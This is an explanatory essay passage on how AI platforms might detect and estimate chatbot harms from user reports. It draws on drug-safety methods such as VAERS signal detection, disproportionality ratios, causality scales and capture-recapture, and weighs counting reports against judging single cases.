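Dai and colleagues tried the betting test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the reports from VAERS, a US government database, and processed them in their original order. With β set to 2 and 29 groups defined by age and sex, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were at the highest risk. The researchers had the advantage of knowing which side effect to look for, though doctors' published cases had already drawn attention to myocarditis in early 2021.

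Their other trial used real mortgage applications from 2019 but simulated the reports. Harm meant being rejected despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and there were 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The table gives averages for the betting test over 100 random orderings. "True risk" is the first flagged group's rate of harm divided by the average rate.

| Who was most likely to report | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True risk | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True risk |
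|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All rejected applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test found groups that really were worse off, even when many of the reports didn't describe the harm in question. But a small increase in β made it much slower, and one of the runs behind the 16,425 figure raised no alarm within 40,000 reports. A faster, less strict version did badly in one setting, where β was 1.6 and most reports came from people with poor finances. The first groups it flagged there had an average true risk of only 1.05.

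### What drug safety has learned from unverified reports

Drug regulators have relied on unverified reports for decades. VAERS, for instance, accepts every report without judging whether the vaccine caused the event, according to *Myocarditis and Pericarditis following COVID-19 Vaccination*. Regulators often lack good figures on how many people took a drug, so they usually compare reports with other reports, a method called *disproportionality analysis*.

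An AI platform could do the same. Suppose that 20 of 200 flags about a new chatbot concern dangerous medical advice, compared with 100 of 10,000 flags about other chatbots. The *proportional reporting ratio* is

(20 / 200) / (100 / 10,000) = 10

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives a common rule for when a result deserves attention: a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. This example easily meets all three criteria.

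They also warn that such ratios can't measure risk or establish a cause. The calculation leaves out the number of users, so the result depends on what else people complain about. If the new chatbot also attracted 1,800 flags for rudeness, its ratio for medical advice, currently 10, would fall to 1, although the advice was as dangerous as before. In drug safety, the ratio is therefore only a first screen. Experts then check whether the suspected side effect is already known and read the individual reports.

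Publicity can also greatly increase the number of reports. New Zealand received 14 reports of side effects from a thyroid drug in 30 years, then more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the manufacturer changed the tablet's inactive ingredients, according to *The Nocebo Effect*. In France, patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects in 2017, mostly from a new formula of another thyroid drug that had received heavy media coverage. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* cites a study that found no pharmacological explanation for the French reports. The patients may well have felt ill, but the counts didn't reliably show what the tablets had done. A widely shared story about a chatbot could similarly increase the number of harm flags.

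### Disagreement about single cases

People who prefer counting flags to scoring them one by one can point out that experts often disagree about what caused a single case. Many drug-safety assessors use a scale from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC), whose categories include "certain", "probable", "possible", "unlikely" and "unassessable".

Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, compared the WHO-UMC scale with the Liverpool tool, a flowchart of specific questions. Four experienced assessors judged 48 cases, with two assessors per case on each method. The two assessors chose the same category in 71% of cases with the WHO-UMC scale (kappa 0.61) and in 46% with the flowchart (kappa 0.27). Detailed forms therefore don't always improve agreement, though the sample was small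 and the assessors were new to the flowchart.

Practice on the same criteria seems to help raters agree. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a first trial in which three experts missed a target kappa of 0.50 or still had cases on which all three differed. After they discussed their differences, kappa was 0.64 in a second trial and 0.76 in the main study of 337 drug assessments. AI models' agreement with the experts' majority ranged from 0.37 to 0.64.

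Even when a panel has classified every case, the total depends on which categories are counted. CIDRAP's opinion article *Manufacturing a scandal* describes a US Food and Drug Administration staff review of 96 child deaths reported after COVID-19 vaccination. Staff rated the link to the vaccine as certain in no cases, probable in two, possible in five and unlikely in 62, and they couldn't assess the other 27. The total is seven deaths if "possible" cases are included and two if they aren't. Yet a memo by the agency's vaccine chief attributed at least ten deaths to vaccination, according to KSL's *FDA memo links 10 child deaths to COVID vaccines*.

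### Harms that nobody flags

A platform can't determine how much harm went unreported from verdicts on single flags or from counts of reports. Perfect precision doesn't guarantee high recall, because volunteers choose what to look for. A team that only tests pictures of different nationalities could be right in every flag and still miss a response that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine.

In medicine, even severe harms often go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction, only 4% of which were reported to the national programme. Under-reporting can also be linked to socioeconomic status. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) found such differences in New York and Chicago, using duplicate reports of the same incident to estimate how readily residents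 report problems to their city. The same method might work for a persistent chatbot fault that many users encounter, but not for an answer that only one person saw.

*Capture-recapture*, a method biologists use to count animals, estimates a hidden total from the overlap between two lists. Suppose users correctly flag 200 harmful conversations in a month. A separate team searches the same month's conversations and finds 150 harmful ones, including 30 that users had flagged. The team found 15% of the conversations users flagged. If its 150 are also 15% of all harmful conversations, there were 1,000 in total, and the users' recall was 20%.

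Capture-recapture requires that appearing on one list doesn't make a harm more or less likely to appear on the other. But obvious harms tend to end up on both. If that raised the overlap from 30 to 60, the estimated total would fall to 500. Comparing the AI Incident Database with the OECD's monitor would have this problem, because both depend heavily on the news. The method is most useful when two searches work separately, cover the same period, and could each have found any of the harms.

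A random sample of ordinary conversations makes a second list unnecessary. Drug researchers do something similar when they follow patients actively instead of waiting for reports. For example, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) estimated under-reporting for two eye medicines by comparing the two approaches (*Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*).

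Rare harms require large samples, though. Suppose reviewers read 5,000 of a chatbot's 10 million conversations and find five harmful ones. The best estimate is 10,000 harmful conversations in total, but the 95% interval runs from about 3,000 to 23,000. If users correctly flagged 500 of them, recall is around 5% but could be from 2% to 15%. The platform could narrow this range by having a classifier pick out likely cases and correcting for the uneven sampling, as Meta does.

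Usually only the developer has the conversations, and reading them raises privacy concerns. A transcript also doesn't show what the user did next. Dai and colleagues argue that reports can reveal problems nobody thought to look for, so sampling should supplement reports rather than replace them.

### Who still needs a verdict

A parent whose child got self-harm instructions from a chatbot won't be satisfied to hear that the number of such reports is normal. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau takes the opposite approach to VAERS by passing each complaint to the bank or other company concerned, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from patterns in these complaints, and they blame the focus on individual cases. But someone who wants their money back may care more about getting a response than about whether anyone finds a pattern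 in the complaints.

An accused developer also needs a decision on the single case, because it can check a specific conversation against its logs but can't refute a count of reports in the same way. A regulator can't always wait for a pattern, since one confirmed case of a chatbot giving working instructions for a weapon would justify action. VAERS combines the two approaches by accepting every report and having experts individually review all reports of serious events. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also leaves room for both, as it asks designers of a reporting system to specify who receives individual events or aggregated statistics.

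I think the case for counting is strongest when a failure is common, fairly mild in any one conversation, and fixable for everyone at once, as the flattery was. Verdicts on single flags remain necessary when the alleged harm is severe or when someone's money, account or reputation depends on the answer. They can also make an alarm more credible. Suppose that staff read all 100 reports in our example and confirm 24 of the group's 30 and 56 of the other 70. The group's share of confirmed reports is still 30%, so false reports don't explain the excess, though a greater readiness to report still might. If the group consists of people who use the chatbot in Spanish, the platform could publish:

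> "People who use our chatbot in Spanish make up 10% of users but filed 24 of the 80 reports that our staff confirmed. They may suffer more harm than other users or be more likely to report it. We don't know how many harms went unreported."
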